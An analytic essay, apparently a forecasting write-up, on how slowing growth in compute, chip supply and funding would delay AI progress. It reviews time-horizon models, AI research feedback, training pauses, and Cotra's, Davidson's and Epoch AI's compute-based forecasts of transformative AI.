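Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of construction. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once. They would rather pay for a tenfold increase and see what it earns before deciding on the next one, so each extra year of construction delays the next decision by a year. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 if that trend continued, but around 2035 with the growing delays.

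The argument has weak points. Investors might learn to use test results to predict returns before a product launches, and builders can sometimes move much faster than usual. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Dylan Patel says data centres now generally take less than a year to build, which is quicker than Epoch AI assumed.

Longer lead times have not slowed OpenAI yet either, since its compute spending has grown threefold a year, faster than the 2.2-fold yearly growth used in Epoch AI's projection. But most of the projects so far have been data centres, and the longest delays in the table are for chip factories.

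### Whether revenue could remove the limits

Todd himself raises the objection to this that companies would pay whatever it took to end a shortage of power plants or lithography machines if it were holding up trillions of dollars of revenue.

The reply is fairly convincing for electricity. Power is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the normal price. A large power plant might take two or three years to build for a customer in a hurry.

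There is plenty of money to expand chip production, but spending it takes years to have an effect. TSMC has invested only about $150 billion over the last five years, and Dylan Patel says that $1.2 billion of EUV machines can support a data centre costing $50 billion, so someone could easily afford more machines. But if revenue in 2028 convinced everyone to expand as fast as they could, upgraded factories would be ready around 2030, and new ones in 2032 or 2033. ASML would also need more from its own suppliers, including the German firm Zeiss, which makes the mirrors. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss make them, and nobody can train more quickly. Each supplier also tends to build less capacity than its customers ask for, because it has been through earlier busts.

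Even a successful expansion of EUV machine production would only modestly speed up the growth of compute. Suppose ASML raised its output by 30 percent every year from 2027 to 2030, going from 70 machines a year to about 200, nearly twice what Dylan Patel expects. The new machines would join hundreds already in use, so the total would grow by about 27 percent a year instead of 20. If chips improved by 30 percent a year, compute would then grow by about 65 percent a year instead of 56.

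AI companies could get more chips by outbidding phone and computer makers for the other half of TSMC's advanced capacity. Doing this over two years would raise compute growth from 1.56-fold to about 2.2-fold a year, but after that there would be no more of this capacity to take from other buyers. AI companies could also use older factories, but Dylan Patel points out that older chips perform far worse than their raw speed suggests when many of them have to work together.

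Trillions of dollars in revenue could plausibly delay the slowdown by a couple of years, but probably not by a decade, unless AI and robots become good enough to build factories much faster than people do.

### Why funding depends on results

A stall can eventually cut funding, as in Todd's long scenario. The cut can be steep because disappointing models reduce both revenue and investors' expectations of future revenue.

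Suppose investors will fund compute up to the revenue they expect next year, and they expect revenue to keep growing at the past year's rate. An AI company takes in $100 billion after a year in which revenue tripled, so investors expect $300 billion next year and fund $300 billion of compute. But the new models disappoint, and revenue reaches only $150 billion. Investors now expect another 50 percent growth, to $225 billion, and fund that much compute. The compute budget has fallen by a quarter even though revenue rose by half. If revenue had tripled again, the budget would have risen to $900 billion.

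Real budgets react more slowly because Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon have other profitable businesses, and contracts already signed will keep chips arriving for a while. Shortages also delay cuts in production. If customers want 130 chipmaking machines and ASML can make only 100, demand can fall by more than a fifth before ASML makes fewer. With demand expected to exceed supply through 2028, disappointing results in 2027 might not reduce chip deliveries until 2029.

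PYMNTS also found evidence that customers will keep paying. It surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large US companies between May and July, and none planned to cut their AI budget. Many expected to wait years for a payoff, though, and they might lose patience if models don't improve for several years.

The growth of these inputs is therefore correlated with how well AI works. A forecaster who picks the growth rate for compute and the odds of a stall separately will give too much weight to combinations such as a decade in which models stall but investment booms.

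### Three input paths

Three growth paths are enough for most purposes. Their growth rates apply from 2031. On the slowing path, growth starts to fall around 2029 and has settled at a steady rate by 2031.

| Path | Compute | Research staff | Compute after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2.5-fold a year | 1.4-fold a year | About 100 times |
| Slowing | 1.5-fold a year | 1.1-fold a year | About 8 times |
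| Frozen | No growth | No growth | Unchanged |

The fast path continues the recent growth in new computing capacity. If each dollar buys 30 percent more compute every year, spending has to grow about 1.9-fold a year to sustain that growth. Starting from $2 trillion in 2030, it would reach about $50 trillion in 2035, roughly half of today's world output. So this path can last a year or two in an ordinary economy, but lasting five would require AI that was already transforming the economy.

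The slowing path is the best default for a world without transformative AI in 2030. It rounds down Todd's 1.56-fold figure and assumes that investors keep paying for all the chips that factories can make. The 1.1-fold figure for research staff is only a guess at growth once hiring gets harder.

A single company could briefly grow its compute faster than the slowing world total by taking a larger share of it. If the company started with a quarter of the total and its compute grew 2.5-fold a year while the total grew 1.5-fold, it would have all of the world's compute in under three years.

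On the frozen path, total compute stays flat because companies buy only enough chips to replace the ones they retire. A plateau in chip production wouldn't be enough. If factories on the slowing path stopped expanding, their output would still raise total compute by about a third in the next year, before retirements. Purchases could fall to replacement level under a strict international pause, or after a funding collapse bad enough that nobody wanted to expand.

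## How much a slowdown in compute delays AI progress

When growth in compute slows, AI progress slows because companies can't enlarge their training runs as fast and their researchers get fewer extra chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. AI systems could make up for some of this by doing more of the research themselves (research feedback). One published model leaves out research feedback and another includes it, so their predictions of progress after the slowdown differ greatly.

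### A model in which progress follows compute

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker derive in four steps the rule that halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. Growth rates here are measured in doublings per year, so slowing compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year halves its growth rate.

1. A model's time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute (C) multiplied by the gain from better algorithms (A). So if Y is the time horizon,

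   growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

   where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent.

2. Better algorithms come from experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

   growth of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β

   A higher λ means that extra experiments help more. A higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly as algorithms improve.

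3. Over time, the extra experiments and the growing difficulty come into balance. If E^λ grows faster than A^β, algorithms improve faster and faster until the difficulty catches up. Growth in A is steady only when both grow at the same rate, which gives

   growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

4. If companies always split their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E both grow as fast as the total. Substituting this into step 1 gives

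   growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute

The rule works only if γ stays constant. Whitfill and his co-authors infer that it does because time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If γ had been changing, the ratio between those rates would have drifted.

They put γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. Time horizons should therefore grow about 0.89 times as fast as compute (0.454 × (1 + 0.95)). If compute grows fourfold a year, which is two doublings, the time horizon doubles about every 7 months, as it did in METR's original data. If compute grows 1.5-fold a year, as on the slowing path, the time horizon doubles only about every 23 months.

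The model also predicts that, among systems built with the same algorithms, time horizon plotted against training compute should form a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. They tested this on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes trained in nearly the same way. They estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and measured some of Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

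A single slope fitted to all 30 data points explained about 91 percent of the variation (R² = 0.906) left after giving each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The trend flattened a little for the largest models, possibly because Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same text, which isn't the most efficient use of compute. Correcting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

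That is a good fit over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though the test covers only two families. It also holds algorithms fixed, so it supports step 1 but can't check steps 2 and 3, where people disagree about what AI researchers could do.

### Why harder milestones slip further

Whitfill and colleagues forecast the delay using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. They assumed that growth after 2030 stays at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, AI would complete one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 percent reliability on the same tasks, the delay would be seven years.

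The delay is longer for the harder goal because more of the progress towards it has to happen after the slowdown. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 7 months until 2029 and every 14 months afterwards. Reaching a goal two doublings beyond the 2029 level then takes 28 months instead of 14, a delay of 14 months. Reaching a goal six doublings beyond it takes 84 months instead of 42, a delay of 42 months. Transformative AI is presumably further off than one-month coding tasks, so a slowdown would delay it by more.

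The delays could also be longer. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ decline as compute grows, R² rose to 0.972 and the delay for one-week tasks went from two years to seven. They treat this as a robustness check, and the flattening it relies on is weak evidence.

The dates no longer hold, however. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an update raised METR's estimate of time-horizon growth from about 3.3-fold to about tenfold a year. The best models already complete 16-hour tasks half the time, so at a doubling every four months they would reach one-month tasks (about 167 working hours) around the end of 2027. If compute growth slows only in 2029, the slowdown won't delay that milestone, only later ones.

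The faster growth also conflicts with the model's assumption that time horizons grow at a constant rate. One explanation is that the one-off shift of compute into reinforcement learning caused the speed-up. If so, growth should return to roughly its old rate, and the model would still hold. The alternative is that AI has started to speed up its own development, which would invalidate the model.

The model can't represent that because experiment compute is the only input to better algorithms in step 2. Researchers don't appear in the formula, so adding a million AI researchers wouldn't speed up algorithmic progress in the model. The model therefore excludes what Whitfill and colleagues call a software-only singularity, in which AI improves algorithms, the better algorithms make AI a better researcher, and the cycle accelerates without extra chips. They acknowledge this and expect the model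 to hold only until such a cycle starts.

The paper also adds human researchers to the formula, giving research labour about two-thirds of the weight and compute one-third. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50, so staff growth makes little difference.

Under the same formula, if compute growth slowed from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year, total human and AI research labour would have to grow about twelvefold a year to keep time horizons growing at the old rate. No company could hire that fast, but AI labour might grow that fast for a while, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers and make each one more capable.

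### A model with research feedback

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the AI Futures Project's model, which has a similar structure. In this model, progress depends on effective compute, and software improvements get harder to find. But research effort depends on much more than experiment compute.

Coding labour comes from human engineers and from AI, which can do a larger share of the coding as effective compute grows. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments a company can run. The value of each experiment depends on research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from the results. AI's research taste also improves as effective compute grows, so better AI can help produce further improvements in AI through both coding and research taste.

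Compute is still the scarcer input. The modellers estimate that ten times as much experiment compute would multiply research effort by about 2.5, while a hundred times as much coding labour would only double it. No amount of coding labour could multiply it by more than about 15. If compute and staff grow as they project, experiment compute accounts for roughly 70 percent of the growth in research effort, excluding AI's own contribution.

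One of the model's milestones is the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Another is superintelligence, or AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. With Kokotajlo's earlier settings, freezing the growth of training and experiment compute had these effects:

| When compute stops growing | Automated Coder | From there to superintelligence |
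|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

Freezing compute two years earlier adds about eight years to the delay. A company that freezes keeps all its chips and loses only the growth it would have had afterwards. If it freezes in 2029 rather than two years earlier, it has had two more years of growth and has only a little over a year of normal progress left.

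Software progress also slows gradually, because researchers still have all their existing chips when the freeze begins. The loss grows as they miss more of the experiments they would have run on new chips, while the remaining ideas keep getting harder.

A simplified version with illustrative numbers gives similar results. Suppose that at the start of 2027 the Automated Coder is 3.2 orders of magnitude of effective compute away, and that the company gains one order of magnitude a year, half from added compute and half from software. A freeze removes the compute half at once. The software half starts at 0.5 a year and falls towards 0.15, with the gap between the two rates shrinking by a bit more than a fifth each year. The company then needs about 12 years to reach the Automated Coder instead of 3.2. If the freeze comes two years later, with 1.2 orders of magnitude to go, it needs about 3 years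 instead of 1.2. The full model gives a shorter time for the later freeze, 2.2 years, presumably because AI would be doing more of the research by then.

A forecaster can't use one figure for the delay from a compute freeze, because the delay depends on how close advanced AI was when the freeze began, and she is uncertain about that. A freeze in 2027 would delay the Automated Coder by about a year if it is nearly here, but could delay it by decades if it is far off. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo has since moved his median for the Automated Coder to November 2027. If he is right, a freeze at the start of 2027 would delay it much less than the table implies.

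### A project with a tenth of the compute

An attack on data centres or a strict treaty could take away chips that companies already have. The AI Futures Model originally didn't handle this case well because it multiplied all the training compute a company had ever used by its latest software efficiency, as if a new algorithm improved models that had already finished training. In the revised version, a company has to spend compute using a new algorithm to benefit from it. Lifland and colleagues found that this change made very fast progress after full coding automation less likely.

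If two companies stop adding compute at the same level of capability, but one also loses 90 percent of the chips it uses for experiments, training and running AI researchers, it progresses about 6 times more slowly in the median simulation than the company that keeps all its chips. The 80 percent interval is 3.5 to 8 times.

Its progress initially falls tenfold, because it can do only a tenth as much training. It then recovers somewhat. Software keeps improving, though more slowly, and each new unit of training is worth more than the old ones. Once things settle down, the slowdown N follows approximately from

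N^(1+β) = r × 10^β

where r is the factor by which the cut reduces research effort and β, as before, is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If r is 2.5 and β is 1, then N² is 25 and progress is five times slower. The slowdown is larger than the drop in research effort because a company with fewer chips needs better software to reach the same capability, so it has to work through more of the hard ideas.

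An interruption that only stops compute from growing pushes most of the forecast back by an amount that depends on the date. If a war destroys most of the chips, progress that would have taken two years with all of them could take more than ten.

### What short pauses do

Short pauses in training have much smaller effects. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

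But the AI Futures Project's modelling suggests it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026) thinks this is a slight underestimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Amodei was talking about Anthropic's position in the race, so his statement doesn't really conflict with the project's estimate.

The effect is small because research continues during the slowdown, and the big run will use what researchers have learned by the time it starts. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged smaller-scale work hasn't stopped. He expected that work to offset only part of the delay, so he seems to think the delay sets progress back more than the model implies.

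A longer-lasting measure is to make companies wait before using each new model for AI research. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying 14 days. Lifland projects that the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about 2 and 4 weeks respectively, if companies kept it up throughout. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

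The delays to full automation of AI research are about as long as the waits. The delays to later milestones are longer, presumably because the wait applies again to each new model, and a slightly weaker AI researcher takes slightly longer to build its successor. These delays are still only months long because, as Gould and Bostock point out, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only a little behind. Gould and Bostock's agreement with Lifland isn't independent confirmation, because both used the AI Futures Project's model. Still, a forecaster estimating the odds of transformative AI in the 2030s can safely ignore a six-week training delay, but not several years without growth in compute.

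### Whether research feedback can cancel the slowdown

If compute growth slows from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year, progress in the first model falls to about 29 percent of its earlier pace. The hazard rate falls by the same proportion for a forecaster who spreads her belief evenly over orders of magnitude of effective compute. To prevent these declines, AI would have to speed up progress by a factor of about 3.4.

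The best evidence so far is Anthropic's doubling in speed, which METR examined in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR used Anthropic's version of a general capabilities index to estimate a speed-up of 1.9 times since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

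The doubling in the speed of progress is hard to explain if progress depends on compute alone, because compute would have had to start growing about twice as fast. Training compute didn't accelerate. Experiment compute might have, but METR's best guess is that AI was responsible for most of the change.

The size of the speed-up is much less certain than its existence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

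If AI really does account for about 80 percent of a 1.9-fold speed-up, its own contribution is about 1.7-fold. That would raise progress from 29 percent of its earlier pace to about half. So research feedback at its October 2026 strength would reduce the slowdown but not cancel it.

A fixed boost to research doesn't permanently raise the rate of progress. It gets researchers through the easier ideas sooner, after which the harder ones slow them down again. The earlier AI 2027 model missed this effect, so AI that doubled research speed would have doubled the growth rate of software efficiency forever. Correcting that mistake and lowering the estimates of how much early AI helps made the forecast date for full coding automation about two years later. AI's contribution to research therefore has to keep growing to keep the hazard rate up after compute growth slows.

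*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident of this because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

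OpenAI's own measurements are more mixed. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October. The agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running models, and people remained central to the work.

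OpenAI also asked researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 percent. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, losing that much compute would reduce research effort by only about 13 percent. This suggests a much smaller benefit from coding agents than METR's figures do, but the comparison is rough, and researchers may be bad at answering such questions.

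There is also a theoretical argument that scarce compute will eventually cap what AI researchers can add. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats research effort as a combination of compute (K) and thinking, or cognitive labour (L), in a formula that lets the modeller set how easily one can replace the other. A simple version is

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

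where K and L both start at 1. If ρ is negative, each input limits what the other can do. With ρ at −0.4, unlimited labour and unchanged compute would multiply research effort by at most 5.7.

This ceiling depends on the balance of compute and labour at the starting point. If a company had today's chips but only one slow researcher, a forecaster who set both inputs to 1 would conclude from the same formula that hiring more researchers could never raise output more than 5.7-fold. Today's companies, with thousands of staff, clearly produce more than 5.7 times what that one researcher could. The formula gives a sensible ceiling only if compute and labour are roughly in balance now. Compute has grown much faster than staff, so labour may be the scarcer input, in which case AI could help more than the ceiling suggests.

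The AI Futures Model is inconclusive about how much a slowdown in compute would delay progress once AI has taken over AI research. It estimates how long each further doubling of AI's boost to research would take from better research taste alone, with no added compute or coding. In the median case, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the one before, so the process gradually slows. But in 38 percent of simulations, the doublings get faster. If the first doubling took six months and each later one took 70 percent as long as the one before, any number of doublings would fit within 20 months, unless the AI reached some natural limit first. If each took 20 percent longer instead, ten doublings would take about 13 years.

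The effect of a slowdown in compute therefore depends on whether research feedback levels off before chip supply tightens, probably around 2028 or 2029. This feedback was already measurable in 2026. If it keeps strengthening until supply tightens, slower growth in compute may have little effect, and the fall in the hazard rate might never happen. If it levels off before then, the first model becomes a reasonable guide again, and progress drops to about a third of its old pace.

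Strong research feedback matters less for forecasting the 2030s than it seems to today, though, because it would probably have produced transformative AI by then. Suppose a forecaster gives strong feedback a 40 percent chance, and thinks transformative AI by 2030 is 80 percent likely if it happens and 15 percent likely if it doesn't. If 2030 ends without transformative AI, her probability of strong feedback falls to about 14 percent. In most of the remaining scenarios, AI never sped up research enough to make up for slower growth in compute. Unless she can see strong feedback happening at that point, she should expect the slowdown to have its full effect.

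## Turning uncertainty about required compute into yearly probabilities

Nobody knows how much effective compute current scaling would need to produce transformative AI, or whether any amount would do it. This unknown amount is the required compute. A forecaster can still get yearly probabilities by spreading her belief over the possible amounts, as Shulman did, and working out how much of it each year's growth covers. Roughly,

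yearly hazard rate = rate per order of magnitude × orders of magnitude gained that year

The rate per order of magnitude is the chance that the next tenfold increase in effective compute will be enough for transformative AI, given that no earlier one was. If that chance is 10 percent and effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude this year, the hazard rate for the year is about 5 percent. Learning that earlier increases were not enough changes the rate per order of magnitude, while slower growth in inputs reduces the yearly growth in effective compute.

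### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). It estimates how many calculations it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. Existing AI systems provided little basis for an estimate, so Cotra used six comparisons with biology, called anchors, and weighted each one. The amounts below are rough midpoints from Epoch AI's summary of her report.

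| Anchor | What training would take | Calculations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About what a brain does while growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A roughly brain-sized network, with feedback in seconds or minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | As for short-horizon, with feedback in hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
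| Long-horizon network | As for short-horizon, with feedback in months or years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | Everything nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | Unknown | 10% |

The horizon is how long a model has to act before its trainers can tell whether a change improved it. They can tell at once when the model is predicting the next word, but it might take years if the model is running a company. Testing each change takes more computation when the horizon is longer, and Cotra called the horizon's length her biggest source of uncertainty.

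Cotra also adjusted for the fact that no one had yet built a transformative model. DeepMind had used about 10²³ calculations, at a cost of about $1 million, to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra argued that if so little compute were enough for a transformative model, some company would probably have built one already. She therefore gave no probability to amounts below 10²³ and reduced the probability of amounts between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability, 10 percent of the short-horizon anchor's, and less than 5 percent of any other anchor's.

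The last row of the table strongly affects forecasts for later decades. Cotra thought 25 percent would be defensible there instead of 10, but she couldn't see how anyone would defend 50. She assumed that transformative AI wouldn't arrive this century if the required compute turned out to be that large.

She expected algorithms to double in efficiency every two to three years and the price of compute to halve every two and a half. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. Epoch AI reports the resulting probability of transformative AI as about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. These figures imply an average hazard rate of 0.8 percent a year in the 2020s, 2.7 percent over the next two decades and 1.7 percent after that. Her 2020 forecast therefore already had the rate rising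 and then falling, though much later and more gently than in recent forecasts.

### The error in Cotra's growth rate

Effective compute has grown far faster than Cotra expected. The blogger Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares her forecast of about 3.6-fold growth a year with actual growth of 10.7-fold. She was fairly close on spending and chip prices. Her big mistake was about algorithms, which improved about threefold a year when she had expected 1.3-fold. She had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months, and assumed that progress on a transformative task would be slower. She warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

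An error like this can shift the projected date by a decade. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ calculations to train, which is 11.5 orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon anchor. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it would reach the anchor in about 21 years, in 2041, but if it grows 10.7-fold a year, it would get there in about 11 years, in 2031.

Other forecasters didn't do better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament whose participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Hadshar put their median forecasts into Cotra's model and got a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, whereas Cotra's own inputs had given about 46 percent by 2050. By 2023 some of the tournament forecasts were already wrong, even though participants had made them two years after Cotra made hers, and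 for nearer dates. By then Cotra had moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040.

The anchors were much less of a problem. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, would barely change the model's estimates, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. The choice of anchors therefore matters little for a median date, but it will matter more for estimating the remaining odds in 2031 if transformative AI hasn't arrived, because the high anchors will then hold most of the remaining probability.

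### Davidson's semi-informative priors

A prior is what someone believes before seeing the evidence in question. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined a person who had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person heard how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI, which Davidson defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what that person should have believed by 2021.

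He started from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, treating each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After n failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2). After 64 failed years, that is 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20 percent over the next 16 years. But for researchers in 1956, the same rule gives a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten.

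Davidson replaced it with a more flexible rule:

chance for the next trial = 1 ÷ (N + n ÷ v)

The chance of success on the first trial is 1/N. Tom Davidson's central choice was 1 in 300, based on how long other ambitious technologies had taken. The number v sets how firmly the forecaster holds her first estimate. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), she starts at 1 in 100 and then sees 100 failures. Her estimate drops to 1 in 200 if v is 1, but only to 1 in 110 if v is 10.

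Davidson's estimates also depended heavily on what counted as a trial. With one trial per calendar year, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4 percent. When each trial was a 1 percent increase in the compute behind the largest training run, it was 15 percent, because compute was growing so fast that many trials would fit into those 16 years. Counting trials by researchers' work gave 8 percent, which was also his overall figure.

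Some of Davidson's inputs are now out of date. He gave slightly more than half the weight to a "conservative" scenario in which the largest training run by 2036 costs $100 million. Epoch AI put the largest run of 2023 at $61 million, and spending has grown greatly since. The framework also leaves out evidence of how close AI is to AGI. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems were far from AGI. Models can now complete 16-hour software tasks, so the omission could instead make those probabilities too low.

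### Epoch's Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI tried to estimate required compute without a biological comparison. Its Direct Approach starts from scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction errors shrink as compute and data grow. Epoch used these to calculate how much text an expert judge would have to read before reliably telling a model's writing from a human's. If the judge needed more text than a scientific paper contains, the model could presumably do the research that such papers report.

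This gives a soft upper limit, because imitating people may not be the way to automate their work that takes the least compute. Epoch AI therefore moved each estimate of required compute closer to 10²⁵ calculations, about the size of the largest training run at the time, by reducing the distance in orders of magnitude to 5/7 of its original value. A requirement of 10³² becomes 10³⁰. If compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, this judgement call means the requirement is met two years earlier.

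Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research criticised Cotra's model for using single numbers for some of its growth rates, which made its forecasts too confident. Epoch AI's model instead draws a compute requirement and a set of growth rates at random, finds the first year in which effective compute exceeds the requirement, and repeats this many times. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of runs that have met the requirement by then. The results were 57 percent by 2030, 85 percent by 2050 and 91 percent by 2100. They imply a hazard rate of roughly 10 percent a year before 2030, 5 percent over the next two decades and 1 percent after that.

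The model's inputs were not very stable. Between July 2023 and January 2024, Epoch AI replaced a staff poll about algorithmic progress with data from computer vision, then revised its growth rates for both algorithms and investment. It also described its estimate of how much slower human judges are than ideal ones as perhaps the most subjective in the model. Epoch lowered the odds that transformative AI requires little compute because 10²⁵ calculations hadn't been enough to produce it, but anyone using the model now would have to lower them again to account for every larger training run since.

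*A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (Epoch AI, 2023) gives Matthew Barnett's own estimate of when transformative AI will arrive. He centred required compute on 10³² calculations with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. After allowing for regulation, war and the chance that his model was wrong, he put the most likely year at 2029 and the median at 2045. His yearly probabilities imply a hazard rate that falls from about 4 percent in the early 2030s to 1.6 percent in the 2050s.

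### A forecast made by hand

The method doesn't need a simulation. One commenter on an AI forum, writing when the leading models had been trained on the compute of 2024, divided the probability of AGI among future orders of magnitude of compute. The commenter gave 10 percent to the first and 20 percent to the second, for a total of 30 percent by about 2030. The commenter gave another 50 percent to the next three, which would take from 2030 to 2045, and 20 percent to anything later. The median was about 2034.

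The commenter's numbers imply that the hazard rate rises after 2030, even though the commenter expected scaling to slow to a crawl after 2029. A 30 percent chance of AGI over the six years before 2030 is about 6 percent a year. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, 50 of the remaining 70 percentage points fall in 2030–2045, which gives a 71 percent chance for that period, or about 8 percent a year. The rate stays up because the commenter was so confident in the next three orders of magnitude and in other work that researchers would have time to do.

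### Two invented priors

Applying two different priors to the same path of compute growth helps show the effects of slower growth and of failure. In this example, effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, and by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year afterwards.

The first rate is close to the recent 10.7-fold growth. It may be slightly high, since Epoch AI's 2.5-fold figure for new computing capacity, combined with threefold better algorithms, gives about 0.9 orders of magnitude a year. The second rate is based on the slowing path, where compute grows 1.5-fold a year, or 0.18 orders of magnitude. If algorithms slow in step with compute, as in the model without research feedback, total growth is a little over 0.3 orders of magnitude a year.

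Prior A gives a 25 percent chance that no reachable amount of compute is enough. It spreads the other 75 percent evenly over the next 12 orders of magnitude, so each one gets 6.25 percent.

Prior B belongs to a forecaster who has no end-point in mind. After x orders of magnitude, she gives a probability of 6 ÷ (6 + x) that transformative AI still hasn't arrived. Her rate per order of magnitude is then 1 ÷ (6 + x), which is Davidson's rule with v set to 1 and very small trials. She starts at 1/6. (Her chance for a full order of magnitude is slightly lower, at 1/7, because the rate is already falling as she moves through it.)

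Both priors describe beliefs at the start of 2027, so they already take earlier failures into account.

| Hazard rate | Growth that year | Prior A | Prior B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 6.3% | 14.3% |
| 2028 | 1 | 6.7% | 12.5% |
| 2029 | 1 | 7.1% | 11.1% |
| 2030 | 1 | 7.7% | 10.0% |
| 2031 | 0.3 | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| 2031, if growth hadn't slowed | 1 | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| 2040 | 0.3 | 3.2% | 2.3% |

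With prior A, the hazard rate drops from 7.7 percent in 2030 to 2.5 percent in 2031, entirely because inputs grow more slowly. At unchanged growth, it would have risen to 8.3 percent. As in the desk example, four failures lower the probability of success anywhere within reach from 75 to 67 percent but raise the probability of success at the next order of magnitude.

With prior B, learning from four failures lowers the rate per order of magnitude from 1/6 to 1/10. Slower inputs then multiply the rate by 0.3, which leaves about 3 percent a year. If growth in compute recovered, the yearly probability would rise, but the rate per order of magnitude would not return to 1/6.

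| Chance of arrival | Prior A | Prior B |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 25% | 40% |
| 2031–2040, as seen from 2027 | 19% | 14% |
| 2031–2040, if not before | 25% | 23% |
| 2041–2050, if not before | 33% | 19% |

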